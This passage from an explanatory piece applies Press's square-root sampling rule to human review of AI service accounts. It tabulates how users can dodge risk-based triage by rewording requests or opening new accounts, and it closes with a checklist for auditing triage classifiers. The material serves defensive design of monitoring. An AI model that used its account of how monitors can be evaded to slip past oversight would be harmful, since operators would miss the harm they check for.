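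The rule assumes that one clean check does not clear an account. This suits AI accounts fairly well, since someone who sent a harmless request yesterday may send a harmful one today, but it does not suit a fixed set of old requests, where reading the same one twice would usually be a waste. If one clean check were enough to clear an account, the operator could check each account once, starting with the riskiest, and would need only about 30 checks on average.

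Reviewers may also fail to recognise harm when they see it. If they recognise it in account *i* with probability *s*ᵢ, Press shows that checks should be proportional to √(*p*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ). Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of harm in the high-risk group but only 20% in the low-risk group, where people have disguised it better. A high-risk account should then get only 1.5 times as many checks as a low-risk one. Poorer recognition increases an account's share of checks because reviewers need to look more times before they notice the harm.

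### When people can lower their estimated risk

Press's calculation assumes the risk estimates are correct. Some of the facts behind a traveller's risk estimate are hard to change, but a person using an AI service can reword a request or open a new account. The next table keeps the same groups of 10 and 90 and assumes the operator does not notice the change. In the middle column, a harmful account that belongs in the high-risk group has a 50% chance of passing as low-risk.

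| How the operator divides its checks | Estimates correct | Half pass as low-risk | All pass as low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| By the square root of risk | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Half uniformly, half by the square root | 83 | 96 | 109 |
| In proportion to risk | 100 | 140 | 180 |

If everyone with harmful aims can get into the low-risk group, uniform checking is best, because they could hide in any group that is checked less. The square-root rule loses all its advantage once half of the high-risk accounts can pass as low-risk. Proportional checking does badly whenever any of them can.

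Splitting the checks evenly between uniform and square-root selection is a reasonable compromise. It requires about three extra checks when the estimates are right and saves 11 when everyone evades them. The uniform half also gives the operator an unbiased sample for measuring missed harm. If that sample shows harmful accounts moving into the low-risk group, the operator can recalculate the risks and shift more checks to that group.

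### A checklist for judging a triage system

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Has the operator found every component that reduces scrutiny? | An inventory of sorters, with matching counts of requests answered and requests checked |
| Can requesters or agents write the evidence for their own labels? | A list of everything the classifier reads and who produces it |
| Does the label change when the same goal looks like an ordinary task? | Flip rates, and recall by task type at a fixed false-positive rate |
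| Can the classifier handle unfamiliar tasks? | Results for whole task types that the operator kept out of training |
| Does it catch the requests that matter? | Recall on harmful requests that the model would answer |
| What happens after a wrong label? | The catch rate of the remaining checks on harmful requests already classed as low-risk |
| Did the answers influence the grading? | Scores for each request that graders gave before seeing the label or the answer |
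| Does a router improve safety? | A comparison with a single model that the operator chose without the test results |
| How much harm is in the low-risk category now? | The size of a recent random sample, the reviewers' own recall, and an upper limit as well as an estimate |
| Who bears the cost of false alarms? | False-positive rates by task and profession |
| Are the results still current? | Test dates later than the last change to the models, thresholds or routing rules |
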